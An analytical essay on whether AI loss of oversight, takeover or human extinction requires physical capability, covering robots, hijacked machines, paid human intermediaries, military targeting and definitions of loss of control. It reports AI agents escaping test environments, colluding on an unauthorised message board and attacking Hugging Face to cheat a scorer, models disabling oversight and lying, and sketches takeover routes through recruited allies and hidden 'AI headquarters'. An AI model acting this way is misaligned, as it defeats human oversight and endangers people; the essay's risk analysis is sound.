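# Loss of oversight, takeover and extinction: what physical capability each would require of AI

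## Why people disagree about whether a dangerous AI needs robots

People who warn about advanced AI fear different disasters. Some fear AI systems that nobody can inspect or switch off, while others fear that such systems will govern in place of people, or that every human will die. A common reply is that a computer program has no body and so can do little harm outside a computer. The strength of that reply depends on the disaster, which people on both sides often don't specify.

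In April 2022, for example, Barnett and Besiroglu posted *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines* on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI risk. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most kinds of work.) They offered to bet up to $1,000 against another member's view that AI might well become extremely dangerous within three to seven years. They listed seven events and bet that no more than one would happen by the start of 2026. Five concerned test scores, programming problems, mathematics or the size of a training run. The other two required a machine that moves: a robot that could wash dishes and stack them in a cabinet about as fast as a person, without breaking any, and a Tesla that could drive itself with fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles. One of them wrote in the comments that it would be baffling if AGI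 were imminent while good self-driving cars and dishwashing robots still didn't exist.

A commenter answered that an AGI "might become a dictator in every country on earth" and still be unable to wash dishes, adding that physical coordination was not required. Someone then asked how an AI could take over the world "without physical capacity", and whether the commenter meant methods such as attacks on financial systems, computer networks and computer-operated weapons.

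People in the thread were picturing different outcomes. A dictator can rule without washing dishes because soldiers, police and clerks carry out his orders. The questioner's examples are attacks, which might not leave the attacker in charge. Barnett meant an AI "capable of fundamentally transforming the world", and doubted that good scores on a handful of benchmarks brought it close. An AI that is to do the world's work does need something like hands. Elsewhere in the thread, one person wrote of a human race with no control over its destiny, and another remarked that money is worth nothing to the dead. Barnett conceded the bet in March 2023 and Besiroglu conceded that December, but any two of the seven events were enough to lose it, so the concessions don't settle whether a dangerous AI needs to be able to wash dishes.

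### What an AI can do through a computer

Most of the systems in this debate are AI agents, which are programs built around a language model. A language model is a system that has learned from huge amounts of text how to continue a passage. A user sets a goal, and the model writes a step, such as a command to open a file or a web page. Ordinary software runs the command and returns the result to the model as text, and the model writes the next step. The loop can go on for hours without human involvement.

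An agent with an internet connection but no body can do much of what an office worker does at a desk. It can write and run software, send email, rent servers, hire a freelancer, and move money if it has the account details. It can also break into other computers. Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* that OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading AI developers, announced in the summer of 2026 that their models had got out of test environments and into real computer systems without permission. One target was Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*.

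A file or a message can also start physical work. *How would AI kill all humans?*, a September 2026 commentary from the Singaporean broadcaster CNA, describes a case from the month before. Researchers at Stanford University used a language model for genetic code to design 16 new viruses, then ordered them from a mail-order laboratory, which delivered them in test tubes. The order cost about $200,000 at most. People both placed and filled that order. An AI could try to get physical work done the same way, through human intermediaries, meaning people who carry out physical tasks for an AI because it pays, persuades, deceives or coerces them.

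Embodiment is an AI's direct control of a machine that senses and moves, such as a robot, a drone or a vehicle. It lets the AI act where no person is present or willing to act for it. An AI controlling a robot in a chemical plant would not have to persuade a technician to open a valve, and it could keep opening valves after the technicians had left. Being good at computer work does not give an AI this ability. In the 2022 thread, the forum member whose forecast had prompted the bet argued that driving and handling objects require modelling the visual world very well and solving control problems that seem to have little to do with symbolic intelligence. On that view, an AI could be an excellent programmer and still be very bad at physical tasks such as kitchen work.

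Robots also affect whether AI needs people at all. *The benevolence of the butcher* considers a policy of keeping AGI "cognitive, no robotics", under which humans would still be needed for food, minerals and steel. The essay doubts this would work, because a society that could not stop itself from building AGI would probably not draw the line at robots. This worry is about people's bargaining position, and it would remain even if no robot ever hurt anyone.

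### Three outcomes and a possible sequel

Loss of oversight means that the people responsible for an AI system can no longer find out what it is doing, or can no longer change or stop it. For example, if an agent copies itself to rented servers in several countries and its developer cannot trace all the copies, the developer has lost oversight of the missing ones, even if nobody has been hurt and no government has fallen. Most writers call this "loss of control", but official bodies define that phrase in more than one way, and people often also use it for much worse events.

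Takeover means that AI systems gain decisive power over states, armies, firms or other institutions against the wishes of the people in them. The dictator of the forum thread is one example. Another would be a country whose ministries, payments and military communications all run through AI systems, and where people end up following the systems' orders instead of the ministers'. If a general seizes a country with the help of an obedient AI, that is a coup rather than an AI takeover, because a human holds the power. Gradual disempowerment also differs from takeover, because people lose influence over institutions step by step as AI replaces them, without anyone seizing power. *How Would AI Actually Kill Us All?*, a Hindustan Times explainer from September 2026, describes a version of this called "enfeeblement", in which humans cede control to machines until they can no longer understand their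 own situation, and uses the film *WALL-E* to illustrate it.

Extinction means that no humans are left alive. An engineered disease would cause it if it reached every island, submarine and bunker and left no survivors. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit organisation that has long warned of this outcome, described it as "the last human drawing the last breath" in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*. A plague that spared one in ten thousand of the world's about 8.3 billion people would be the worst event in history, but it would not be extinction, because some 830,000 people would still be alive.

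Replacement means that AI systems and their machines keep running and growing after humans are gone. Extinction can happen without it. An AI might release the disease and then stop running within weeks because the power stations would fail without staff. Replacement requires machines that can do the staff's work and build more machines. Soares had this in mind when he told the same reporters that robots able to make energy infrastructure, factories and further robots would be "a new mechanical life form". The researcher Ajeya Cotra uses the term "self-sufficient AI" for systems that could manage this.

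The physical requirement of an outcome is the least that must happen in the physical world for the outcome to occur, whoever or whatever does it. It is easy to confuse this with the separate questions of who could do it and whether the AI itself must be good at it. For example, a virus has to be made before it can infect anyone, but that does not mean the AI has to do the lab work itself.

The thesis at issue is that an AI needs more physical capability for takeover than for loss of oversight, and more still for extinction. Loss of oversight may require no body at all. Takeover requires influence over people and institutions, whether or not machines back it. Extinction may require substantial physical means, and if machines are to replace humans, they also need a working economy of their own. The thesis would be false if no AI could keep control of a state without its own robot soldiers,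 or if an AI could cause human extinction with one well-written email to a laboratory. It would matter much less in practice if each outcome led quickly and reliably to the next, because once oversight was lost, the AI would be well on its way to causing extinction.

### The public debate of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and gave his reasons on X. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Coxon wrote that AI's own builders sincerely think it "could kill us all" before the end of the decade. In lines that Huamani quoted, he also predicted systems that could hack anything and "acquire real power and resources". The most widely quoted lines don't explain how an AI that had acquired power would go on to kill everyone.

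Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, backed Coxon within hours. (Alignment is the work of making an AI's goals match what people intend.) He wrote that "AI could kill all humans" and put his personal estimate above 10% within the next decade, which is a claim about extinction in the strict sense. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) printed his words in full, but Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described the missing plan as one for keeping superintelligence "under human control". The subject had shifted from extinction to loss of control, and a reader could take the 10% figure to apply to both.

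A third Anthropic researcher, Samuel Marks, was more careful. Writing in a personal capacity, he said that AI developers believe their technology could cause "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)". The words in brackets allow for outcomes that people survive, such as permanent subjection to machines. Nolan quoted the sentence only as far as "human extinction", omitting the brackets, which were perhaps always the part most likely to be dropped. Nathan Lambert, in Interconnects' *One resignation turned the embers*, attributed the episode's reach to fear, which he called the simplest story.

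Some people move from loss of control to extinction deliberately, because they believe the first would cause the second. Soares argued that escaped AIs with no interest in people would, by default, "just transform the world into a configuration that we cannot survive". Listeners who do not share this belief hear one claim swapped for another. The explainer in the Hindustan Times first describes loss of control as AI agents pursuing their own goals and destroying humanity in the process, but later says that not all loss of control involves extinction and that AI might keep people as pets.

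Blurring extinction with other outcomes is most misleading when people give probabilities. "P(doom)" is insiders' shorthand for a personal guess at the probability that AI causes a catastrophe. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) presents p(doom) figures as estimates of the odds of AI "killing off humanity", then notes that some people mean literal extinction by "doom" while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. The article on the extinction debate puts Geoffrey Hinton's 10% to 20% for human extinction next to a 25% from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for things going "really, really badly". Nolan compared Hubinger's figure with a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers by the group AI Impacts. The typical respondent gave 5% to AI causing extinction "or similarly severe outcomes", and 10% when asked specifically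 about humanity losing control of advanced AI. Nolan called the 10% close to Hubinger's number, which it is, but Hubinger was estimating the death of all humans within ten years, and the survey's wording was broader.

Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined the board of its non-profit, distinguishes losing control of AI from the deaths that might follow. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) estimated the risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He expects people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they build it without better alignment, and wrote that "if that happens then most people could die". He therefore treats the death of most people, which would fall short of extinction, as a possible result of losing control.

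Christiano's later figures were harder to follow. In November, Constantin (2026) reported Christiano's estimate of takeover risk in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. Christiano may have become more worried in two months, the September and November figures may have measured different things, or both. Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved"*, quoted two more figures from a lecture. Christiano put the chance of a takeover at "something like a coin flip" if developers build AI as fast as they can. He also gave perhaps a 20% chance that within a year misaligned AI would stop his listeners from going about life normally, because they were dead or enslaved or had suffered collateral damage. The 20% cannot be an estimate of extinction, since it includes people who are enslaved but alive, although Wilkins introduced both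 figures as the odds of a "world-ending AI takeover".

In the September debate, as in 2022, writers who explained the researchers' fears told the public to forget about robots, while sceptics kept asking about the physical world. Tom's Guide's *How AI 'Could kill us all'* focuses on code, incentives and AI systems with the autonomy to operate inside the infrastructure that civilisation depends on, and hardly mentions androids. In the CNA commentary, a professor objected that the old thought experiment of a superintelligent AI that turns all matter into paperclips "confuses intelligence with power", because factories need planning permission and opponents can go to court or block the bulldozers. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, told Scripps News that policy has to rest on a "chain of physical evidence". Both were answering the claim that AI will kill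 everyone, and the objection about planning permission does not apply to an agent that copies itself to a rented server.

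## What counts as physical capability

The claim that a dangerous AI "needs physical capability" could mean that a physical event must happen, such as a house being knocked down, that a machine must do it, or that the AI must be good at operating the machine. For example, an AI could knock down a house with a bulldozer by driving it or by hiring a driver and sending the address. It might also be a city's planning software and put the wrong house on the demolition list, so that the city sends its own crew. The house is knocked down in all three cases, but the AI needs to know how to drive a bulldozer only in the first.

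### Three questions in one phrase

"Physical capability" combines three questions: what the physical requirement is, who or what meets it, and whether the AI needs the skill itself or only access to someone or something that has it. To demolish a house, for example, several tonnes of steel must hit a wall. A robot, a labourer or a council crew could do this, and the AI needs to be able to drive only if it has nobody to drive for it.

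A disaster would take physical work, but the AI would not have to be able to do that work itself if someone else could do it. Sceptics sometimes overlook this. People who worry about AI can make the opposite mistake of treating the work as done because someone else could do it. The work would still take materials, time and skilled people, and somebody might notice and stop it.

Access to other people's physical capabilities also takes skill. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), a legal paper on AI agents that hire people, argues that such an agent gains "all the physical capabilities a human actor has access to", such as driving cars and moving objects. But an employer who cannot weld still has to find a welder, explain the job and judge whether the joint will hold. An AI that relies on people for physical work likewise has to be good at hiring and instructing them, and at checking their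 work so that it doesn't accept faulty results.

An AI could act on the physical world through five means: robots it controls, machines already connected to networks, people, institutions that command force and industry, and an industrial base that repairs and reproduces itself. These overlap, since an army has drones as well as soldiers. They differ mainly in who has to cooperate with the AI and for how long.

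### Robots that an AI controls

AI systems already run some robots, mostly in tidy surroundings. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) describes three experiments in which a language model wrote the scripts for a liquid-handling laboratory robot, which assembled DNA as intended. It also describes another system that steers a two-armed robot through routine work with living cells about as well as a person does it by hand. A laboratory bench is a relatively easy place for a robot to work because most things on it are where the engineers expect them to be.

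Robots do worse elsewhere. *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes a "reality gap", in which a model that has learned to move in a simulation often fails to act as intended in the real world. It also notes that companies were slow to pair the new robot-control models with good enough hardware. Robots cannot learn hand movements from the internet, so robotics companies now pay people to film themselves doing the dishes (Komando, 2026, *Robotics companies pay people to film themselves doing dishes and chores*).

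Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* tells a story of AI causing human extinction, argue on their website page *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?* that software limits today's robots more than hardware does, so a smart enough AI could take over robot bodies and use them well. The filmed chores fit that view to some extent, since the companies lack training data. If the view is right, better AI would make many existing robots more capable almost at once, but if hardware is the main limit, even a brilliant AI would have to wait for somebody to build better hands.

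### Machines already connected to networks

An AI would not need to be given a robot if it could take over machines that are already running. A cyber-physical system is a machine or plant run by software, such as a power grid, a car or a factory line, and many of these systems take instructions over a network. Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025), in *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, a paper from the US research organisation RAND, examine the mobile ones, including self-driving cars, drones and household robots. They warn that millions of robots may be "a software update away from embodying AI-enabled adversaries".

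The danger they describe begins with a weakness that many robots share. A hostile state, or even an AGI acting on its own, uses it to send out malicious instructions, and each robot carries them out using its onboard intelligence. By then the robots are already inside homes, warehouses and ports, because their owners bought them to work there. Perlo and colleagues report that researchers have already demonstrated one part of this. Robots inherit a weakness from the language models that run them, which lets an attacker word a request so that the model ignores its safety rules.

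RAND's threat table covers three kinds of attacker and four levels of harm. An individual with hijacked robots could stalk a family or extort money, and at worst cause one mass-casualty event. The cell for catastrophic damage by individuals is blank. Organised groups could cause several mass-casualty events, and hostile states could wage "general warfare" with humans, AI and robots together. The table has no row for an AI acting alone, although the text says that a misaligned AGI could coordinate attacks on the scale of a state's. In the paper's most detailed example, hijacked vehicles and drones attack the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach. That would put about a million people at direct risk and disrupt a third of US container shipping, a national disaster that most of the country would survive.

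A software update can change how a machine uses its motors, but it cannot add an arm. Vermeer and colleagues make the same point by comparing a hacked Roomba robot vacuum cleaner with a hacked humanoid. Their worst cases need robots that can move around freely, handle objects dexterously and carry enough computing power to run an AGI. Most connected machines lack at least one of these abilities. A hijacked lorry can crash, for example, but a person or a far more dexterous robot would have to load it with explosives.

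The proposed limits follow from this. Vermeer and colleagues suggest allowing only what a robot's job requires, and banning or closely regulating robots that combine all three capabilities in some sensitive settings. Their other options include:

- keeping AGI out of the software that controls mobile robots, and using narrower AI for navigation and tasks;
- stopping AGI from writing or downloading robot controllers without direct human authorisation;
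- allowing software updates only while a robot is wired to an authorised charging station;
- banning weaponised, generally capable robots from all civilian settings.

They concede that most of these restrictions have drawbacks. People want to buy robots that can do any household job, but those are also the robots an attacker would most like to have. Inspectors would struggle to check millions of machines, and manufacturers could comply with the wording of a ban while defeating its purpose. RAND also wants authorised people to be able to steer a malfunctioning robot by encrypted radio, which is sensible but leaves open one of the channels an attacker would look for.

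### People who act for an AI

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argues that AIs could be dangerous without bodies. He says they could recruit human allies, operate robots and military equipment remotely, and earn money through research and trading. He compares them to a huge population of highly skilled humans on another planet who are trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet. People would be right to worry about those humans, he argues, and so should worry about AIs without bodies, which could also be very numerous.

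According to an appendix, AIs trying to avoid being switched off would need somewhere safe to run, which Karnofsky calls an "AI headquarters". They could recruit people with lies, threats or promises of good treatment later, and give these allies valuable inventions or instructions for making money. The allies would rent servers and buy property in their own names. Since the premises would officially belong to humans, the authorities might not notice anything wrong. Inside, the AIs could do research, run factories and build robots and weapons.

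If Anyone Builds It gives a similar answer: an AI could pay, blackmail or trick people, or just ask them for help. It compares the AI to crime bosses who ran their empires from prison, and mentions a language model that accidentally brought hundreds of people to a Halloween parade that did not exist. The parade example shows that text can draw a crowd, but going to a parade is easy and enjoyable. The crime boss is a better comparison for difficult work, but he already has an organisation whose members know their trade and expect to be punished if they cheat him. An AI that started with an email account would have to build that organisation.

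Since February 2026, AI agents have been able to find and pay people for physical tasks through a website called RentAHuman. In one early listing, an AI offered $100 to anyone who would stand in a crowded spot holding a sign that read "An AI paid me to hold this sign", according to The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans*. The site reported 539,000 registered workers within two weeks, according to *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026), which argues that such markets make it much easier to recruit accomplices. Demand looked much lower. The News International's *Rent-a-Human lets AI agents hire people for real world tasks* counted about 80 active agents when the site had 81,000 workers. Qazinform's *AI now hires humans for physical world tasks* noted that some jobs reportedly drew several applicants and still went undone, and that people seemed to be setting up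 many of the tasks themselves.

The boldest claim on the book's website is that a superintelligent AI might need only "a couple of assistants with access to a biolab". *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest thing to a test of that idea, a randomised trial. The researchers gave 153 people with almost no laboratory experience a fully equipped laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 77 people to use the leading language models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. They switched off the models' safety filters for dangerous biology. Everyone worked without human guidance on five tasks, three of which formed the core of a procedure for making a virus from a known genetic sequence.

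Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Biologists and experienced forecasters had predicted 27% and 12%. The AI group got further through the procedures. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more people completed the step with AI than without it. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, and it could easily have missed a real benefit. Both groups said YouTube was the most useful resource.

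The result is evidence against the idea that anyone can do expert physical work if an AI gives the instructions. It is much weaker evidence about Karnofsky's allies, who would mostly rent servers and buy buildings, which plenty of people already know how to do. It also doesn't rule out the two assistants in the biolab, because an AI choosing assistants would presumably choose trained biologists. In the trial, the participants directed the work and consulted the AI when they chose to, and 40% of the AI group never showed it a picture of their work. On the other hand, the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and simplified some of the work, so novices starting from nothing would have had a harder time.

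Four new frontier models came out while the trial was running, according to Luca Righetti, one of its senior authors, writing for METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) has since found that novices with AI beat both novices without it and some experts on biology tasks done entirely on a computer. Chan and colleagues conclude from the evidence so far that AI helps mainly with digital work and less with physical work, but they also cite critics who think people exaggerate how much laboratory work depends on practical know-how. The trial gives those critics some support, because more than half the novices without AI succeeded at one task that experts had expected to require hands-on teaching.

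The developers have raised their own assessments too. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 treats the model as having reached the company's lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons, which concerns help with known weapons rather than new ones. OpenAI has released a model specialised in biology, GPT-Rosalind-5.5, which it rates "High" for biological and chemical risk but below "Critical". We can't infer from these risk judgements how many of the 153 novices would finish the work with a current model, but it would be surprising if the number were still four in 77.

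### Institutions that already command force and industry

Software can contribute to enormous destruction without any physical skill by feeding information to an army, which already has missiles, people who know how to fire them and a chain of command to direct them. The clearest case so far is the US-Israeli attack on Iran that began on 28 February 2026. US forces used Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines satellite images, drone video and other intelligence, picks out targets and recommends weapons. Anthropic's language model Claude, running inside Maven, ranked the targets by importance and drafted legal justifications for the strikes, according to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026). O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that the attackers hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours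 and 13,000 within a month.

A girls' elementary school in the city of Minab was hit on the first day. Counts of the dead differ; O'Connor gives 156 civilians, 120 of them children. The site had once been part of a military compound. According to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, an intelligence analyst reportedly noted changes there in 2019 but entered them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database.

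People disagree about what part AI played. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* summarises a Bloomberg report in which officials familiar with an internal Pentagon investigation blamed old intelligence, a rushed timetable and too much reliance on AI. The officials said some staff had expected Maven to flag outdated information. Palantir answered that it was not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Former military officials had already blamed humans in March. In November, Iran's representative told the UN Security Council that the United States had used Maven and Claude to identify targets and supply coordinates, according to Tehran Times' *The Silicon Valley kill chain* (2026). The Pentagon had not published its findings by late November.

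Palantir and the investigators may both be right, since the data could have been wrong before Maven used it and the staff could have trusted Maven to catch the error. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* notes that nothing in the available reporting shows that an AI decided by itself to attack the school, and the US commander said that humans kept the final decision. But a person with very little time to review each target may exercise little judgment. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that meaningful human control over what gets hit was becoming harder to ensure.

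So AI can affect the use of missiles without being able to launch one, but that is much less power than commanding an army. The US government chose the war, and nobody has shown that Maven or Claude pursued an aim of its own. To turn the same army against its government, an AI would have to deceive or win over officers who had their own sources of information and could refuse. Force also has limits for those who command it, since Iran was still attacking US forces in the region after nine months and many thousands of strikes.

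### An industrial base that repairs and reproduces itself

Armies and robots wear out, and they need spare parts, fuel and computer chips, as well as the machines that make these. The human economy currently provides all of this. It is the only existing industrial base that can maintain and reproduce itself, and it relies on billions of people who must be fed and who train their successors.

Karnofsky imagines AIs starting with a headquarters that grows by earning money, buying more property and computing power, and building more factories. He notes that the AIs could buy through human allies or from people willing to deal with them. The headquarters could therefore become very powerful while people still mined its copper and repaired the power lines. To do without those people, it would need machines for all their jobs. Today's humanoid robots cannot do them all, and much of what factory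 workers know has never been written down.

People could also become dependent on robots. Vermeer and colleagues warn that if robots take over repair work, too few trained people may be left to restore power and transport after an attack. Losing those skills would weaken people's position well before any AI could run an economy alone.

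## Losing the ability to correct an AI

People can correct an AI system only if they can notice when it is doing something wrong and then change or stop it. A bank loses this ability if its staff can still stop its loan-approval software but can no longer tell when they should. Writers on loss of control disagree about whether the loss has to be permanent. An AI that people can't correct for a weekend needs much less physical capability than one they can never correct again, so whether the AI needs a body depends partly on the definition.

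### Five definitions of loss of control

The *International AI Safety Report*, a scientific review with contributions from more than 100 experts, grew out of a summit of governments in 2023. In the 2026 edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) use "loss of control" for cases in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it would be extremely costly or impossible. The previous edition described cases with no clear path to regaining control, so the new definition also covers those where a path exists but is extremely costly. The report distinguishes two forms of loss of control. In the active form, AI systems undermine oversight, for example by hiding what they do or resisting shutdown. In the passive form, people lose control because they rely on AI for so many decisions, without any AI resisting them. The chapter on loss of control deals almost entirely with the active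 form.

The EU sets a lower bar for loss of control. Its Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI, which guides developers in following the AI Act, lists it as one of four systemic risks that they must assess. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) quotes the code's definition: "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The word "reliably" makes this quite broad. A shutdown command that failed one time in ten would arguably count as loss of control, even if the second attempt always worked.

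*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a RAND report for emergency planners, defines loss of control as a failure of human oversight to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. Because the definition includes consequences, an agent that escaped human oversight and then did nothing might not qualify. That makes some sense for people who have to decide when to declare an emergency, although Somani and colleagues found that AI companies had no clear threshold for doing so.

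At Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) reviewed the existing definitions, found no consensus and proposed three degrees instead. They placed 12 scenarios from the literature on a graph with two axes. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly, and persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm. The degrees they drew from this are:

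- deviation, which causes some harm or inconvenience but is fairly easy to contain, and falls below the economic threshold that US agencies use for national-level events;
- bounded loss of control, which causes great damage and is difficult and perhaps very expensive to contain, but not impossible;
- strict loss of control, which is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction.

In Stix and colleagues' scheme, only strict loss of control is irreversible, and there is no category for an AI that nobody can ever correct but that does little harm. For example, an agent that runs on forgotten servers for decades and sends a few spam emails would be permanently out of control without being a catastrophe. Such cases may be missing because Stix and colleagues used economic impact as a proxy for both severity and persistence. They also say that none of their boundaries is exact.

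In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. They argue that a person or group needs four things for this: the ability to set and change goals, a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, enough capacity to deal with obstacles, and subordinate parts whose goals fit the overall one. They are concerned with whether people can still get food, shelter and company, rather than whether people can command a particular machine. People can therefore lose control without any AI gaining it. If faulty purchasing software left a town's shops empty, for example, the residents would lose some control over their food supply without the software gaining any.

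The definitions differ in how permanent the loss must be, but none requires the AI to do anything physical.

| Definition | Must the loss be irreversible? | Does it mention anything physical? |
|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio and colleagues) | Nearly: recovery must be impossible or extremely costly | No |
| EU Code of Practice | No | Only shutdown, which can be a software command |
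| RAND (Somani and colleagues) | No | No |
| Apollo Research (Stix and colleagues) | Only for strict loss | Only in the consequences, such as extinction |
| Goal-setting (Chin and colleagues) | No, control comes in degrees | Yes: physical power is part of the capacity that people need |

Only one of the definitions involves physical power, and in that one it is people who may have too little. A fire service with too few engines, for example, has less control over fires however good its plans are, even though fires are not intelligent.

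In other industries, "loss of control" often refers to a much more physical event. Stix and colleagues found that it can mean a car turning away from the driver's intended path, an aircraft leaving its flight path or a nuclear chain reaction that ends in an explosion. In cybersecurity, it can mean that someone has seen personal data without permission. The AI definitions are closer to the cybersecurity sense, although people who hear the phrase may well picture something physical, such as a car going off course.

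### How correction can fail inside a computer

To correct an AI, someone has to notice the problem, someone with authority has to decide to stop it, and that person needs a command that the computers will obey. Suppose a firm has an agent that pays its suppliers, and the agent starts sending money to the wrong accounts. If the agent's records are false, nobody learns that anything is wrong. If a junior clerk notices but the finance director trusts the agent more than the clerk, nobody with authority acts. If the agent has changed the passwords, or another copy of it is running somewhere else, the payments will continue even if the director orders them stopped. In each case, the firm loses the ability to correct its agent without the agent doing anything physical.

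Barrett and colleagues borrow a similar model from safety engineers, who use it to describe chemical plants and aircraft. In this model, a controller receives reports from sensors and acts on a process through actuators, the parts that carry out its decisions. At a chemical plant the actuator might be a valve, and if the control room fails, a worker can often turn it by hand. When people supervise an AI agent, the sensor is usually a log and the actuator is usually more software, so the nearest part they can operate by hand is the power supply. Barrett and colleagues also stress that an AI can work exactly as its developers trained it to and still create a hazard, because the danger can lie in how the parts interact.

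The capabilities that worry experts fit this picture. Bengio and colleagues list seven, while noting that the list is incomplete and that experts disagree about which combination an AI would need:

- agentic capabilities, which means making and carrying out plans, delegating tasks and using many kinds of tools without supervision;
- deception, which means systematically producing false beliefs in others;
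- theory of mind, which means inferring what people believe and want and how they reason;
- situational awareness, which means using information about itself and its surroundings, such as the fact that someone is testing it;
- oversight evasion, which means getting around monitoring or disabling it;
- persuasion, which means convincing people to believe or do something;
- autonomous replication and adaptation, which means creating or maintaining copies or variants of itself.

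None of the seven skills is physical. An agent's tools could include a robot but don't have to, and an AI may be able to persuade people to do physical work. Replication comes closest to being physical, since every copy has to run on a computer. But someone else has already built that computer and pays for its electricity, so the AI needs an account on it rather than the ability to build hardware.

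The same chapter mentions machinery, but as something that people connect an AI to. Bengio and colleagues argue that for people to lose control, a capable AI must also tend to use its capabilities against human control, and people must deploy it where it has the opportunity. They describe a deployment by how critical the connected systems are, what the AI can reach and what it has permission to do. An agent in charge of an energy grid could do far more damage than a customer service chatbot, but the operators could lose control of either one in the same way, by not knowing what it was doing or having no command that worked.

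People could lose control of an AI even if it had no unwanted goals. Stix and colleagues describe a "state of vulnerability", in which advanced AI systems have, or could get, enough access, permissions and capability to cause a loss of control as soon as something triggers it. The trigger could be a misaligned goal or a malfunction, and they argue that malfunctions would still happen occasionally even if somebody solved alignment. They therefore recommend giving a system no more permissions than its task needs, and watching for AI systems that persuade their users to grant more.

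### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged that existing AI systems posed no immediate risk of loss of control. In laboratory tests, models given a goal to achieve "at all costs" had disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about it. But the models failed at long tasks and often could not adapt to unexpected obstacles. They also could not reliably complete key steps in copying themselves, such as passing the identity checks needed to rent computing power. The copying results came from models such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7, which are now several generations old.

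In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) graded 19 studies of AI models rather than the models themselves. Their October review covers eight properties that overlap heavily with the *International AI Safety Report*'s list, and again none of them is physical. Three of the reviewers independently judged whether each study measured the property it was meant to measure, whether it covered the whole of that property, and whether the result would hold outside the experiment. The review's overall rating for loss of control was "weakly plausible". This rating describes the evidence, not the probability of loss of control, and means that there is some support, with serious limitations.

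Strategic deception had the broadest support, with seven assessments. The two studies of autonomous replication had conflicting results, so the reviewers called that property "speculative". No study did well on whether its results would carry over to real use. For the most dangerous properties this may never improve much, because nobody can responsibly test whether an AI can escape by letting it really try. The reviewers add that they probably picked too many striking studies, since null results attract less attention, and that they covered only models available by mid-2025.

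Uuk and colleagues rated situational awareness "weakly implausible", while Bengio and colleagues wrote that models now regularly recognise when someone is testing them. The two groups probably mean different things by the term. Uuk and colleagues wanted proof that a model has knowledge of itself and has not just memorised text about similar models. This distinction hardly matters to someone trying to oversee the model, because if it behaves well in tests and badly afterwards, the test results are misleading whether or not it has knowledge of itself.

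The largest real incident so far happened too late for the review to cover. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks attacked Hugging Face. In August, two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They concluded that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 joined the attack. Many had received tasks that happened to be impossible, and they seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could cheat it.

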